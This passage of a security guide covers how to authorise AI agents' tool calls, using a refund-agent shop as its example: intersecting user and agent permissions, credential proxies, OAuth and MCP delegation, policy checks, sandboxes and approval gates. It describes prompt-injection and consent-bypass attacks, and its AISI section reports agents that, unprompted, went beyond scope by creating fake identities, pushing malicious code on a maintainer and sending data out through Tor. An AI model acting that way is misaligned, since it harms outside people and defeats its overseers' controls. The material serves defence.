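A token that names both the user and the agent lets the receiving system apply both sets of limits. ISM-2157, one of the Australian Signals Directorate's September controls, recommends that every tool an agent uses be subject to the user's access controls and to a separate authorisation for the agent and its task. The agent can then take an action only if the user may take it and the agent is authorised to take it for its current task. For amounts of money, the lower limit applies, so a member of staff who may refund up to £100 can't issue a £200 refund through an agent whose limit is £500.

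Ordinary code can compute this intersection. Red Hat's *When an AI agent acts on your behalf* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a policy engine, a program that evaluates written rules, stores each agent's allowed scope and does the computation. Because the agents don't do the check themselves, an injected instruction can't make them skip it.

The rule needs some thought when users ask for things they can't do themselves. The shop's customers have no access to the payment system, so a literal reading would block every refund. The shop first has to write down what a customer is entitled to claim, such as the price of their own order, and treat that as the customer's permission. The rule then gives these results:

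| Customer | Proposed action | May the agent do it? | Is the customer entitled to it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-1042 | Refund £45 on order 7781 | Yes, up to £500 | Yes, as the buyer | Allowed |
| C-1042 | Refund £450 on order 7781 | Yes, up to £500 | No, the order cost £45 | Refused |
| C-2093 | Refund £45 on order 7781 | Yes, up to £500 | No, C-1042 placed the order | Refused |
| C-1042 | Open C-2093's record | Yes | No | Refused |
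| C-1042 | Change C-1042's delivery address | No, it has no tool for this | Yes, on the website | Refused |

In the last row, the limit on the agent blocks the address change. C-1042 can change the address in person, but the agent can't, even if a stranger has put instructions to do so in the ticket. The shop's checklist item might read, "Verify that each tool refuses a call that only the agent, or only the user, is permitted to make." This test belongs in AISVS chapter 5, on access control and identity, or chapter 9, on agents.

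The rule does little when the user has wide permissions. EchoLeak worked on documents that the employee was entitled to read, so a check on the employee's rights would have allowed every retrieval. The rule also doesn't cover who sees the result. The Cloud Security Alliance's *When AI agents serve shared workspaces authorization must follow the audience* gives the example of a finance chief's agent that answers in a shared Slack channel and reveals executives' pay to junior analysts. It proposes extending the intersection to everyone who will receive the answer. That would prevent the leak, but in a channel with hundreds of members the agent might be able to say very little.

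### The patching agent

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe an agent that installs security patches on a company's devices. The company has given it broad write access to the file system. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch everywhere and, "while you are at it", to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, removing logs that could have been evidence of whatever the insider had been doing.

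The insider is an ordinary user making an open request, so there is no hidden instruction for a classifier to find. The operating system checks permissions only for the agent's account, which is allowed to write to those files, so it permits the deletion.

The intersection rule would stop the deletion at the tool call. The insider has no right to delete firewall logs, so deletion is outside U even though the company has carelessly included it in A. If the insider were an administrator with that right, only A could stop the deletion. An authorisation limited to patching would do so, because installing a patch does not require deleting firewall logs.

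The check has to take the requester's identity from the login. If the agent reads it from the prompt, the insider can claim to work in IT. Applied strictly, the rule would also block the patch, unless the company gives ordinary staff the right to request one. As with refunds, staff can have that right without having any access to the files.

### One identity for each agent

ISM-2133 recommends giving each agent a unique identity, separate from staff accounts. The shop enters this identity in its agent register. Under ISM-2143, applications should not share credentials with one another or across development, testing and production. Otherwise, a key stolen from a test server would also work on the live payment service.

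The Coalition for Secure AI permits collaborating agents to share a service identity that carries a group label, which ISM-2133 would not allow. The ISM's rule is better where any agent in the team can make payments or delete data, because an investigator will want to know which agent acted. The coalition is stricter than the ISM about copies of the same agent, and recommends a separate identity for each running instance. If the shop runs five copies and one misbehaves, it can then disable that copy and leave the other four running.

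### Keeping secrets out of the context window

An agent needs credentials to do its job, but the model never needs to see them. Anything in the context window can end up in the model's output, so someone who files a ticket asking for "the key you use for payments" might get it. The harness may also copy the context window into logs that many people can read.

A proxy, a program that relays requests, can add the credential after the model has finished writing:

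1. The model writes a tool call that contains no credential.
2. The harness adds the identities of the agent and the customer and sends the call to the proxy.
3. The proxy checks the call against its policy and its list of permitted destinations, fetches the credential from a secrets manager, and attaches it to the request.
4. The receiving service answers, and the proxy removes any credential from the answer before it returns to the harness.

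The list of destinations is essential because, without it, an injected instruction could make the agent call an attacker's server, and the proxy would attach the key. Coalition for Secure AI guidance also requires such gateways to fail closed for highly capable agents, so that they block requests when a policy check breaks.

Coding agents are harder to protect because the model can use a shell. Programs often keep credentials in environment variables (settings that the operating system passes to a program when it starts), and a single shell command can print them. The MCP server that holds a credential should therefore run in a separate sandbox from the shell.

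To test this, the shop can give a test agent a fake key with distinctive text, have it handle tickets that ask for the key, and search the recorded prompts and outputs. The text should never appear in them. A proxy only prevents credential theft, though, and an attacker who controls the model's choices can still make the agent use the credential. The intersection rule therefore has to apply to every call that passes through the proxy.

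### Expiry, rotation and revocation

ISM-2141 recommends short-lived credentials, issued as needed, over long-lived static ones. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests that delegation tokens last seconds to minutes. This gives a thief little time to use a stolen token, but a program making 60 refunds a minute at £500 each could still take £150,000 in five minutes. Limiting the token to customer C-1042's own orders would reduce the possible loss to what C-1042 had spent, so narrow scope matters at least as much as a short lifetime.

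Another safeguard is to bind a token to a cryptographic key that only its rightful holder has, so that someone who copies the token can't use it without the key. The Coalition for Secure AI's MCP guide recommends a form of this called DPoP, in which the program proves with each request that it holds the key.

Some systems accept only static keys. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends keeping these keys in a central secrets manager and changing or revoking them if they may have been stolen, turn up unencrypted in storage or on a network, or are no longer needed. For planned rotation, the shop can issue the new key, deploy it, and revoke the old one after a short grace period. AISVS sets no interval for this, so the shop has to choose one.

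After a credential is revoked, someone should try to use it and confirm that the service refuses it. This test would have shown Cline's maintainers that they had deleted the wrong npm token.

Revoking an agent's credential is not enough if the agent has passed authority on. The coalition recommends that revoking a delegation also invalidate every delegation made from it. That rule could cut off a shared agent when only one of its users has left. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a design that avoids this by revoking a single link in a graph of delegations. The shared agent keeps its access as long as one independent path of authorisation remains valid.

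### How OAuth and MCP carry delegation

OAuth is a standard that lets a user grant an application limited access without giving it a password. Applications use it, for example, when they show a screen asking for permission to read your calendar. The Model Context Protocol builds on OAuth, and its current specification, *Authorization* (2026), is dated 28 July 2026.

Suppose a courier offers an MCP server with delivery records, and a member of the shop's staff wants an agent to use it. The exchange runs as follows:

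1. The harness contacts the server without a token. The server refuses, and its reply says where to find its authorisation details and which scope the request needs, such as `deliveries:read`.
2. The harness finds the courier's authorisation server and opens its page in a browser. The employee logs in and approves the access.
3. The authorisation server returns a one-time code, which the harness exchanges for an access token. The harness names the courier's MCP server as the token's intended recipient in both requests.
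4. The harness sends the token with every request, and the MCP server must reject any token that was not issued for it.

The fourth step stops an attacker from using a token meant for one service on another. The specification also forbids an MCP server from passing the token on. If the courier's server needs data from a postal company, it must get a separate token there. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that the postal company's logs might otherwise show the wrong source for the request, which would make an investigation harder.

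An MCP server that connects many applications to an outside service can also let an attacker bypass user consent. If the server identifies itself to the service under one fixed name, the service may store a user's approval of that name in a browser cookie. An attacker can then register a malicious application with the MCP server and send the user a link. When the user opens it, the service finds the cookie and skips the consent screen, and the attacker receives a code that gives access as that user. The MCP specification therefore requires the server to ask for consent separately for each application.

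If an agent later needs more access, the server can reject the call and list the missing scopes. The harness then requests a new token with both the old and new scopes. This is convenient for a long task, but the agent's permissions only grow during the task. The shop should return to the smallest set of scopes for each new ticket.

Long tasks also make short expiry times harder to use. The Agentic AI Foundation points out that agents may keep working long after the user has gone, which makes refresh tokens more important. A refresh token lets the harness obtain new access tokens without asking the user again, so someone who steals one may keep access well beyond an access token's five minutes. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires authorisation servers to replace refresh tokens regularly for clients that can't keep a secret, such as programs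 on users' own machines.

Employees who see many consent screens may approve whatever appears. ISM-2137 recommends that only an authorised administrator grant consent to outside OAuth applications. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) now has a stable extension that suits this policy because it lets an organisation grant access to MCP servers centrally, through the system that manages its staff accounts.

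Authorisation remains optional in the protocol, however. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening*, a vendor's analysis of the July release, welcomes its fixes but notes that the specification still doesn't cover agent identity, delegation, audit or the authorisation of individual requests. An MCP server can follow every rule on tokens and still be unable to identify which agent is calling, so an organisation that wants the intersection rule has to build it itself.

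### When agents call other agents

Token exchange, an extension to OAuth, can produce the two-name token described earlier. The agent presents its own credential and the user's token to the authorisation server, which issues a new token naming both the agent and the user (*AI Identity*, 2026). Without this step, agents tend to replay the user's token or rely on a broad API key, as in the first two arrangements.

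If the first agent passes work to a second, the exchange can be repeated, and each new token can record the earlier actors inside the `act` field. But this record does not limit what each agent may do. Suppose an employee who is allowed to read orders and issue refunds asks a coordinating agent to check an order, and gives it read-only permission. The coordinator passes the job to a payment agent, which requests a token with permission to issue refunds. Because the employee is allowed to issue refunds, the authorisation server might grant the request. The token would then record every actor correctly but give the payment agent a permission that the coordinator never received.

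*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) identifies this gap and proposes a rule to close it. The permissions at each step of the chain must be a subset of those at the previous step (Kᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Kᵢ, where Kᵢ is the set of permissions at step i), so they can never grow. The software that performs the delegation enforces this rule, even if an agent in the middle of the chain is malicious. The drawback is that a coordinator must hold every permission its helpers will need, even though it may be the agent that reads the most untrusted text. The shop can reduce that danger by issuing the coordinator a refund permission that only the payment agent can use.

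*Bounded Agents* (2026) points out two further limits of the OAuth mechanisms. They don't restrict which permitted operations an agent may combine, and they don't account for what it has already done. A token that allows an agent to read customer records and send email lets it do one right after the other. There is also no standard format for a chain of delegations, so partners' systems may be unable to read a company's delegation records.

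Until standards improve, the Coalition for Secure AI advises organisations to set a maximum length for internal chains. An organisation should at least limit the scope and lifetime of whatever it delegates to outside agents. For the shop, the easiest solution is to keep the refund agent working alone.

### How MCP servers authenticate in practice

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) covers 7,973 live remote MCP servers, identified by sending MCP requests. Of these, 40.55% required no authentication, 29.00% used a static token or API key, and 30.45% used OAuth.

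*Exposed by Design* (2026) found weaker authentication in a live audit of 414 internet-facing servers, where only 34, or about 8%, used OAuth. Most of the others were open or used static tokens, some of which were predictable or empty. Across a wider pool of 640 servers, the researchers counted 687 tools that offered shell command execution without authentication. The two studies probably differ on OAuth because they selected their servers differently, so neither percentage is a safe estimate for all MCP servers.

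*Exposing the Unseen* (Goldberg), an earlier survey by the security company Knostic, reports 1,862 exposed servers. The team checked 119 by hand, and all of them listed their tools to anyone who asked. Letting anyone list tools is less serious than letting anyone run them, and a server that offers only public documentation may reasonably be open. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) counted 12,520 reachable services four days after scanning began in April 2026, and more than 21,000 by 6 May, though some of that increase must come from the scan becoming more complete.

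The damage an open server could do depends on the credentials behind it, which the scans can't show. Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* describes servers that require no authentication from callers but connect to internal systems with a stored token. This is the worst case of a shared service account, because anyone on the internet can use it. The shop can test its own servers from an outside network by checking that every tool rejects calls with no token, an expired token, or a valid token issued for a different server.

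## Authorising each tool call

A valid token identifies the agent and the customer it is acting for, but it doesn't show that the shop owes that customer £45. The shop also needs a policy check, in which ordinary code outside the model decides whether to allow or refuse a proposed tool call.

### How a policy check works

For the refund agent, each check has four steps:

1. The model proposes a tool call, such as `issue_refund` with order 7781 and £45.
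2. The harness parses the call and adds facts from its own records: the agent's identity, the logged-in customer and the ticket the agent is working on.
3. Code compares the tool, the parameters, the user, the task and the history of earlier calls with a written rule.
4. If the rule allows the call, the harness runs it. If the rule forbids the call, or no rule covers it, the harness refuses and gives the model a reason.

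The harness has to refuse any call that no rule covers, because nobody will think of every harmful call in advance. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system that checks the rules that forbid a call before those that allow it, and blocks any call that matches neither. Telling the model why a call was refused lets the agent carry on with the legitimate part of its task. In the paper's example, an agent tries to forward a user's inbox to an attacker, is refused, and then posts the summary the user had asked for. The shop should keep these reasons out of its replies to customers, because a fraudster who learns that refunds above £50 go to staff could claim £49 to avoid the check.

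Checking only the tool's name catches very little. *ToolFence* tested 285 proposed calls that a correct check should refuse, adding one comparison at a time. Checking the tool's name refused 31 of them. Checking where the parameters came from refused another 23, checking the stage of the task another 113, and counting earlier uses of the permission another 113. The combined checks missed five and refused none of the 227 legitimate calls. The researchers invented some of the violations, including the calls at the wrong stage and the repeated calls, so the counts don't indicate how common each kind is. They do show that a check with no memory of earlier calls can miss many violations.

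### Why the model can't set its own permissions

*MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri et al., 2026) gives an example that also involves a refund. Alice asks her agent to return $1,500 that Bob overpaid. The agent reads her transactions, where an attacker, Eve, has left a note that imitates Alice and requests that $1,500 be sent to Eve. If the model that reads the note also decides whether the payment is allowed, the note can cause it both to propose the payment and to approve it. A second model acting as a judge may read the same note and be misled too.

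Model judges are also inconsistent. Ma and colleagues asked a model judge 50 authorisation questions 20 times each, with identical wording, and it gave the same verdict every time for only 32% of the questions.

Developers use model judges anyway, because nobody can write a rule for every task that a general assistant might receive. The coding agents Codex and Claude Code combine broad permission rules with a model's judgement of individual actions. In one of the *ToolFence* tests, a judge that reviewed every call reduced the rate of successful attacks from 45.4% to 7.0%. A sensible compromise is to let a judge refuse calls that the code would allow, but never override the code's refusals. The shop's judge could then hold back a suspicious £30 refund, but the code would block a £600 refund even if a ticket fooled the judge.

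The harness also has to repeat the check on every call, because a decision made at start-up goes out of date. A permission calculated at 10.00 won't reflect a limit that staff lower at 10.05 because they suspect fraud.

### The refund agent's rule

In plain pseudocode, the shop's rule for `issue_refund` looks like this:

```text
to refund an amount on an order for a ticket:
    lock the order and the day's total

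    if the order's customer is not the ticket's customer:  refuse
    if the amount is zero or less, or above the price:     refuse
    if the order already has a refund:                     refuse
    if the amount is above £50:                            ask staff
    if the day's total + the amount is above £3,000:       ask staff

    add the amount to the day's total
    mark the order as refunded
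    release the lock, then pay
```

Every fact in the rule except the order number and the amount comes from the shop's own records. The first condition applies the intersection rule, since it checks both what the customer is entitled to and what the agent may do. The second blocks negative amounts, because a "refund" of −£1,000 would reduce the day's total and make room for another £1,000 in refunds.

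Without a rule allowing only one refund per order, the agent could refund a £450 order in nine instalments of £50 and never need approval. This rule will also block some honest requests, such as a customer's second claim on an order in which two items broke. The shop could send those to staff as well.

Locking the order stops two copies of the agent from both refunding it, and the day's total needs a lock too. If the total were £2,960 and two copies read it at the same moment, each could approve a £40 refund, bringing the total to £3,040. With a lock, the second copy has to wait and then reads £3,000.

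The code adds the refund to the total before it pays. If the payment service doesn't respond, the shop doesn't know whether the money was sent. ToolFence keeps the amount reserved until the harness can confirm what happened, and returns it to the allowance only if the call did not run. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a stricter system that never returns the amount. That system is simpler to build, but an hour of failed payments could use up the shop's whole allowance without any customer receiving money, so ToolFence's approach suits refunds better.

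### What the daily limit caps

The code sends any refund that would take the day's total above £3,000 to a member of staff, so the agent can't exceed that limit on its own, whatever the model writes. Copies of the agent issuing 60 refunds of £50 a minute would reach the limit in one minute, and then it would hardly matter whether staff noticed after 15 minutes or five hours. Without the £50 and £3,000 limits, the agent could issue £500 refunds at the same rate, costing £450,000 in 15 minutes.

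The cap holds only if every payment goes through this code. A second tool that used the same payment key would have no limit. Refunds that staff approve don't count towards the £3,000, so the shop's total refunds on an ordinary day can exceed it.

The time at which the total resets also matters. If it resets at midnight, an attacker who starts at 11.58 p.m. can take £6,000 within minutes, £3,000 on each side of midnight. Counting the refunds of the past 24 hours instead prevents this.

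The limit also has to be high enough to cover refunds to honest customers. The shop's 90 daily refunds below £50 could total almost £4,500, so a £3,000 limit is enough only if they average about £33 or less. The shop should check its past refunds before choosing the limit. If the limit is too low, staff will have to approve small refunds every day, and somebody will eventually raise it far too high.

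The rule still allows plenty of fraud. A customer who bought a £45 lamp and falsely claims that it arrived broken meets every condition. A group with enough such orders could take up to £3,000 a day, or £90,000 in 30 days if nobody notices. Each false claim needs a real order, so the group has to pay for the goods first, but it then keeps both the goods and the refund. Its claims would also use up the daily refund allowance, leaving honest customers to wait for staff. A further limit of, say, two automatic refunds per customer in 30 days would force the group to open many more accounts.

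To test the cap, the shop can issue 60 refunds of £50 on a test system and confirm that the sixty-first goes to staff. It should then repeat the test with two requests arriving together when only £50 remains.

### Sandboxes, outgoing connections and budgets

A policy check covers only the calls that pass through it, and it works best when a call has a few well-defined fields. A coding agent's shell tool has one field, which can contain any command. A rule that checks the command's text is unreliable because there are too many ways to write the same command. A sandbox restricts what the command can do, however the model wrote it. The sandbox for a coding agent might contain only the project's files, with no credentials and no connection to other machines.

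A sandbox can also cover tools whose calls bypass a policy check. Shi and colleagues built Progent so that users could add it to a finished agent as a proxy, but they note that the proxy can't protect tools built into the agent, because calls to those tools don't go through it.

Many sandboxes leave the network open, so outgoing connections need a separate limit. The refund agent's harness only has to reach the model provider, the shop's database, the payment service and the email service, so the firewall should block everything else. The checklist item might read, "Verify that a program running inside the harness's environment cannot reach an unlisted address."

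Budgets limit how long an agent can keep trying. When the harness refuses a call, the model receives the reason and may try a variation, so an agent under an attacker's influence could try dozens. Even without an attacker, an agent can get stuck in a loop and run up a bill with the model provider. The shop might allow each ticket 20 steps, three minutes and 50p of model usage, after which the harness stops and passes the ticket to staff. At 400 tickets a day, that limits the daily bill to £200. The harness has to keep the counts outside the context window, and the agent must have no tool for raising the limits.

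### The AI Security Institute's test

In July 2026, agents tried to cause serious harm on the open internet without any attacker telling them to, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which agents using seven models tried to solve cyber security challenges on simulated networks. AISI had isolated the agents in virtual machines but left the internet connection open so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the model developers' filters against misuse.

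In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions that went beyond the test and affected or targeted real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. Another agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm.

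The agents did this to complete their task. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the permitted scope. But AISI does not think the mistake fully explains the behaviour, because agents also did it when they had all the instructions they needed.

No agent tried to break out of its sandbox. The sandbox protected AISI's systems, but the open connection left everyone else's exposed. AISI's monitoring raised an alert on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, when it detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff ended all the runs within an hour. An outgoing filter could have blocked the first connection to an unlisted site on 25 July.

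The conditions were unusually permissive, and AISI can't yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere or how far the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario. But restricting outgoing connections works whatever the answers are. AISI already used finer network controls in its other evaluations, and it now requires justification before giving any agent internet access.

The restriction has to distinguish downloading from posting. The agent submitted its malicious code to GitHub, which is also an obvious place to get tools, so a list of permitted sites that included GitHub would not have blocked the submission. A local copy of the approved tools would have given the agents what they needed without any outside connection.

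A team can also be wrong about which of its agents can reach the internet. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The search had missed another set of transcripts, from evaluations that also turned out to have internet access, and those contained a fourth incident. Testing the connection from inside the sandbox is more reliable than checking a record of the sandbox's configuration.

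### Permitted calls that add up to a forbidden result

An agent can cause a breach even when every tool call it makes is authorised. For example, an agent allowed to read customer records and send email could leak the records by reading them and then emailing them out. Errico (2026) calls this compositional risk in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*.

It is more practical to write rules about running totals, like the £3,000 limit, or about the data that the calls carry than to forbid each dangerous sequence, because there are too many sequences to check. An agent with four tools has 16 ordered pairs of calls, which a person could review in an afternoon. With 30 tools there are 900 pairs and 27,000 sequences of three.

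Agenra checks tool calls using sensitivity labels attached to every value, as in FIDES. When the agent combines two values, the result takes the higher label. In Shivakumar and colleagues' main example, an agent has to email Alice a public summary of a private report, and the rule for email allows only public data. If the agent pastes part of the private report into the summary, the combined text counts as confidential and the harness refuses to send it, whatever sequence of calls produced it. This protection depends on the tool that makes the summary, which is allowed to lower the label. If that tool leaves a secret in its output, the check will let the secret through.

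An attacker can also divide an instruction among several records, so that the harmful call looks like a necessary step by the time the agent reaches it. ToolFence did worst against these long attacks, which succeeded in 29.4% of cases on the model Qwen3-max and 38.3% on Llama 3.3-70B, compared with 76.3% and 82.1% without a defence. None of the simpler AgentDojo attacks succeeded against ToolFence, so good results on short tasks may not carry over to agents that work through long ones.

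### Who writes the rule

The shop can write its rule by hand because the refund agent has one job. An assistant that both books flights and pays invoices needs different permissions for each request, and researchers disagree about who or what should write them.

In Progent, a model uses the user's request to write a policy listing the tools and parameters the task needs, and it proposes changes as the agent learns more. An SMT solver, a conventional program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, then compares the old policy with the new one. The harness applies the new policy automatically only if it allows no call that the old one would block. Any other change needs approval.

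Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. Alice asks for a summary on Slack, so the model proposes allowing Slack messages, which someone has to approve. When the agent finds the user's Slack name, the model limits messages to that name, and the harness applies the change at once. If an injected instruction later causes the model to add a tool for sending email, the solver flags the addition. In tests on AgentDojo, only 6% of policy changes needed approval.

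Progent reduced the rate of successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. Shi and colleagues measured the 1.0% rate with every policy expansion approved automatically, to simulate a careless user. The reduction therefore comes mostly from the model's skill at writing narrow policies, and the solver's guarantee contributed little. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

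ToolFence also has a model write the permissions, but specifies where each sensitive parameter must come from. A payment's recipient might have to match the user's request, or a particular field in a bill that the user named. These source requirements provide most of the protection. Without them, the attack success rate in one test rose from 5.1% to 24.0%. If the agent needs a permission that the first model left out, a separate model decides whether to grant it. Without that option, the agent completed 36% of its tasks under attack instead of 44%.

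In MetaPermit, people write a fixed policy in advance, and a model answers five questions about each proposed call. Does the user want an action at all? Is the goal clear? Is the action risky? Does the tool serve the goal? Does the request justify the parameters? The policy turns the answers into a decision. For the payment to Eve, the model answers that the request doesn't justify the recipient, and the policy blocks the call. An auditor can see which answer led to the refusal, which is an advantage over a judge that only outputs yes or no.

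MetaPermit's decisions still vary because the answers they depend on vary. Over 20 repetitions, it gave the same decision every time for 42% of questions, only ten percentage points more than the direct judge. It also led the agent to complete far fewer tasks when requests were open-ended. With the model Qwen3-235B, it reduced the share of shopping tasks that the agent completed under attack from 45% to 9%.

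These three systems all assume that the person making the request is honest. That suits an employee with a personal assistant, but the refund agent takes requests from strangers, some of whom want to cheat. For example, the five calls that got past every ToolFence comparison all came from one task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as a new landlord's. The check allowed the payment because the account came from the request. The shop therefore can't let a customer's request determine what the agent may do, however carefully a model interprets it.

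Agenra is closer to what the shop needs. The application's developers write the rules, and each action needs permission from two lists, one for the user and one for the application. The code that makes the decisions comes with proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They show, for example, that no permission can exceed its quota and that a tool result can't add a permission. The proofs don't cover the Python code that connects the decisions to the tools, and they can't show that the developers wrote the right rules.

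Widening a permission can also block a legitimate task and allow a forbidden one. Suppose an agent may delete file B once and file A once, with the permissions listed in that order, and a developer widens the first to cover either file. If the agent deletes A first, it uses up the first permission, so it can no longer delete B but can delete A again. Agenra includes a check that compares the old and new rules. Of 51 changes that the researchers wrote, the check approved all 21 that kept the existing tasks working and none of the 30 that broke one. It doesn't establish that a change is safe, so the shop should run both its legitimate and its forbidden test cases after any edit.

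AARM specifies what such systems should do, and anyone may build one. The system must intercept each action, keep the context of the session, evaluate the action, enforce the decision and record it. Errico sorts actions into four classes. The first is forbidden actions, such as deleting a production database, which the system always blocks. The second is actions that are normally permitted but are blocked if they don't fit the user's request. The third is actions that are normally blocked but are permitted if they fit the request, as when a user asks the agent to "clean up my test data". The fourth is actions for which the evidence is unclear, which the system postpones. AARM doesn't specify how to judge what the user meant. If a builder uses a model for this, the model can permit actions in the third class, and those decisions are subject to all the weaknesses of a model judge.

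| System | Who writes the rule | Proved or measured | Cost in completed tasks | What it must assume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | A model, for each request | Proved: no new permission without approval. Measured: attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo | Little or none | An honest user and a careful approver |
| ToolFence | A model, for each request; another model grants additions | Measured: attacks fell from 21.2% to 0% on AgentDojo with Qwen3-max | 2 percentage points without an attack | An honest request and reviewed tool descriptions |
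| MetaPermit | People, once; a model describes each call | Measured: none of 7,545 attacks led to a harmful call with the model MiniMax-M2.7 | 9 to 12 points under attack on two large models | An honest request and correct descriptions |
| Agenra | The application's developers | Proved: quotas and origins of data. Measured: correct results on 51 rule changes | Depends on the rules; a poor edit can block a whole task | Correct rules, honest tool declarations, one call at a time |
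| AARM | The organisation | Nothing to measure until someone builds it | Depends on the implementation | A reliable way to judge what the user meant |

The shop should write its refund rule by hand and enforce it in code, as Agenra does, though a rule with five conditions hardly needs Agenra's proofs. Progent or ToolFence would make more sense for an assistant used by the shop's own staff, where the requests vary and the people making them are usually honest. Even there, a handwritten limit on payments should override any policy the model writes. Progent supports this with fixed rules that the model's policy can't weaken.

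### OWASP's Agent Control Standard

A team that builds its own harness can put a policy check anywhere in it, but a company that buys an agent often can't, because the supplier may offer no place to attach one. OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* addresses this by defining hooks, points at which an agent platform pauses and lets outside code inspect what is about to happen. A company could then write a policy once and enforce it on agents from several suppliers.

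The security company Zenity originally developed the standard, according to the trade news site Forkast. It is free to use under an open-source licence. NHIMG describes hooks that run when a session starts, when an agent calls a tool, when it reads or writes memory, and when it starts another agent. The last two are useful because a check on tool calls alone could miss a false entry being written to memory. The standard also covers event records and a live list of each agent's components. Pillar Security, a vendor that contributed to the standard, says simple deployments can start with a small mandatory core and add the other parts later.

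The standard provides places to apply rules but doesn't supply the rules. A platform could provide every hook while its owner allowed unlimited refunds, so the shop would still have to write its five conditions. Buyers should also check whether a product's hooks can block or change a call, because a hook that can only observe a refund won't stop it. The roadmap in a copy of the project's repository, *Agent Control Standard*, doesn't extend the Model Context Protocol to refuse or modify calls until a third version.

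The initials ACS can also cause confusion, because Microsoft's Agent Control Specification shares them. That specification uses a portable file to define where and when an agent's policies apply. A buyer whose supplier promises "ACS support" should ask which of the two the supplier means, and then ask to see the product block a tool call.

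## Human approval of high-impact actions

The shop's refund rule allows some refunds, refuses others, and sends those above £50 to staff. These larger refunds need an approval gate, where the harness blocks an action until a named person approves it. A person may notice problems that no rule covers, such as a complaint that doesn't fit the product, but people who approve requests all day soon stop reading them. A team should therefore ask for approval rarely and make each request easy to judge.

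### Choosing the actions

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. They also recommend putting a checkpoint before system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records, and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

The shop can do this with rough figures. Suppose 1% of proposed refunds are wrong, and the 90 small refunds average £30 while the ten larger ones average £200. Checking a small refund then saves an average of 30p, and checking a larger one £2. If a check takes two minutes and staff are paid £15 an hour, each check costs 50p. Reviewing the small refunds would therefore lose money even if staff caught every mistake.

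Likelihood is the least reliable of the three factors because an attacker can change it. Fraudsters could cause half of one day's small refunds to be wrong, so the shop also needs its daily limit. The team should require approval for any action that could do very large or permanent damage, no matter how rarely the agent has got it wrong.

With the £50 threshold, the shop's staff review ten requests a day, which takes 20 minutes. If they had to approve every tool call, at four calls a ticket, they would review 1,600 requests a day. Even at one minute each, that is almost 27 hours of work, or more than three full-time jobs.

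The agencies want system designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. Otherwise, a ticket claiming that a manager had already agreed to a £400 refund might persuade the agent not to ask for approval. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), a study of approval for agents, tested a similar trick where the agent claimed that a user had requested a change to its memory. The policy allowed such changes without approval, so the attack succeeded under every design tested. The shop can let its agent ask for approval more often than the rule requires, but not less often.

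### What the published lists require

Until September 2026, ISM-2113 covered only actions that an organisation had itself defined as risky. Since then, the Australian Signals Directorate has recommended requiring approval before any sensitive or high-impact action. An organisation could have met the old wording by defining almost nothing as risky, but it would struggle to claim that paying out money is neither sensitive nor high-impact. The word "sensitive" is still open to interpretation. Its ordinary meaning includes opening a customer's record, in which case staff would have to approve 400 lookups a day.

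OWASP's *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, a chapter of the April 2026 AISVS draft, requires human approval for privileged or irreversible actions such as code deployments, financial transfers, changes to user access, destructive deletions and external notifications. Read literally, this covers all 100 of the shop's refunds and all 400 of its emails. The shop should write down why it lets code decide on small refunds and standard emails, list the limits on them, and get its assessor's agreement before the audit.

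The draft left the definition of high-risk decisions to its chapter 14, but the released standard has only 12 chapters. Some requirement numbers also changed. Rotation of agent credentials was 9.4.4 in the draft, and OWASP lists it as C9.4.3 in version 1.0. Beard confirms that the released version covers human approval of high-impact actions. The numbers below come from the draft, so a team should copy the exact wording and numbers for its checklist from version 1.0.

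### How a sound gate works

Suppose the agent proposes a £180 refund for a coffee machine. The gate has five steps:

1. The harness runs the policy check, stores the proposed call and stops. Nothing reaches the payment service.
2. Ordinary code builds an approval page from the stored call, showing the customer, the order, its price, the proposed amount and any earlier refunds.
3. A member of staff logs in with their own account and approves or refuses.
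4. The approval service computes a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that nobody can produce without a secret key. The tag covers the exact parameters, the requester, the ticket, an expiry time and a nonce, which is a random value that the service uses only once.
5. Just before paying, the harness checks the tag against the call it is about to execute. It refuses if anything differs, if the approval has expired or if someone has already used the nonce. It also repeats the policy check.

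Each property of the gate prevents a different failure:

| Property | Draft requirement | Level | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harness blocks the action until it has verified an approval | 9.2.1 | 1 | The refund goes out while the request is still waiting |
| The page shows every parameter in full | 9.2.2 | 2 | Staff approve "refund for order 8125" without seeing the amount |
| The approval covers only those parameters, that requester and that context | 9.2.3 | 2 | Staff approve £180 and the agent pays £480 |
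| The approval works once | 9.2.4 | 2 | The agent uses one approval to pay £180 twice |
| The approval expires | 9.2.5 | 2 | The agent pays on Friday, after the customer has accepted a replacement that staff offered on Tuesday |

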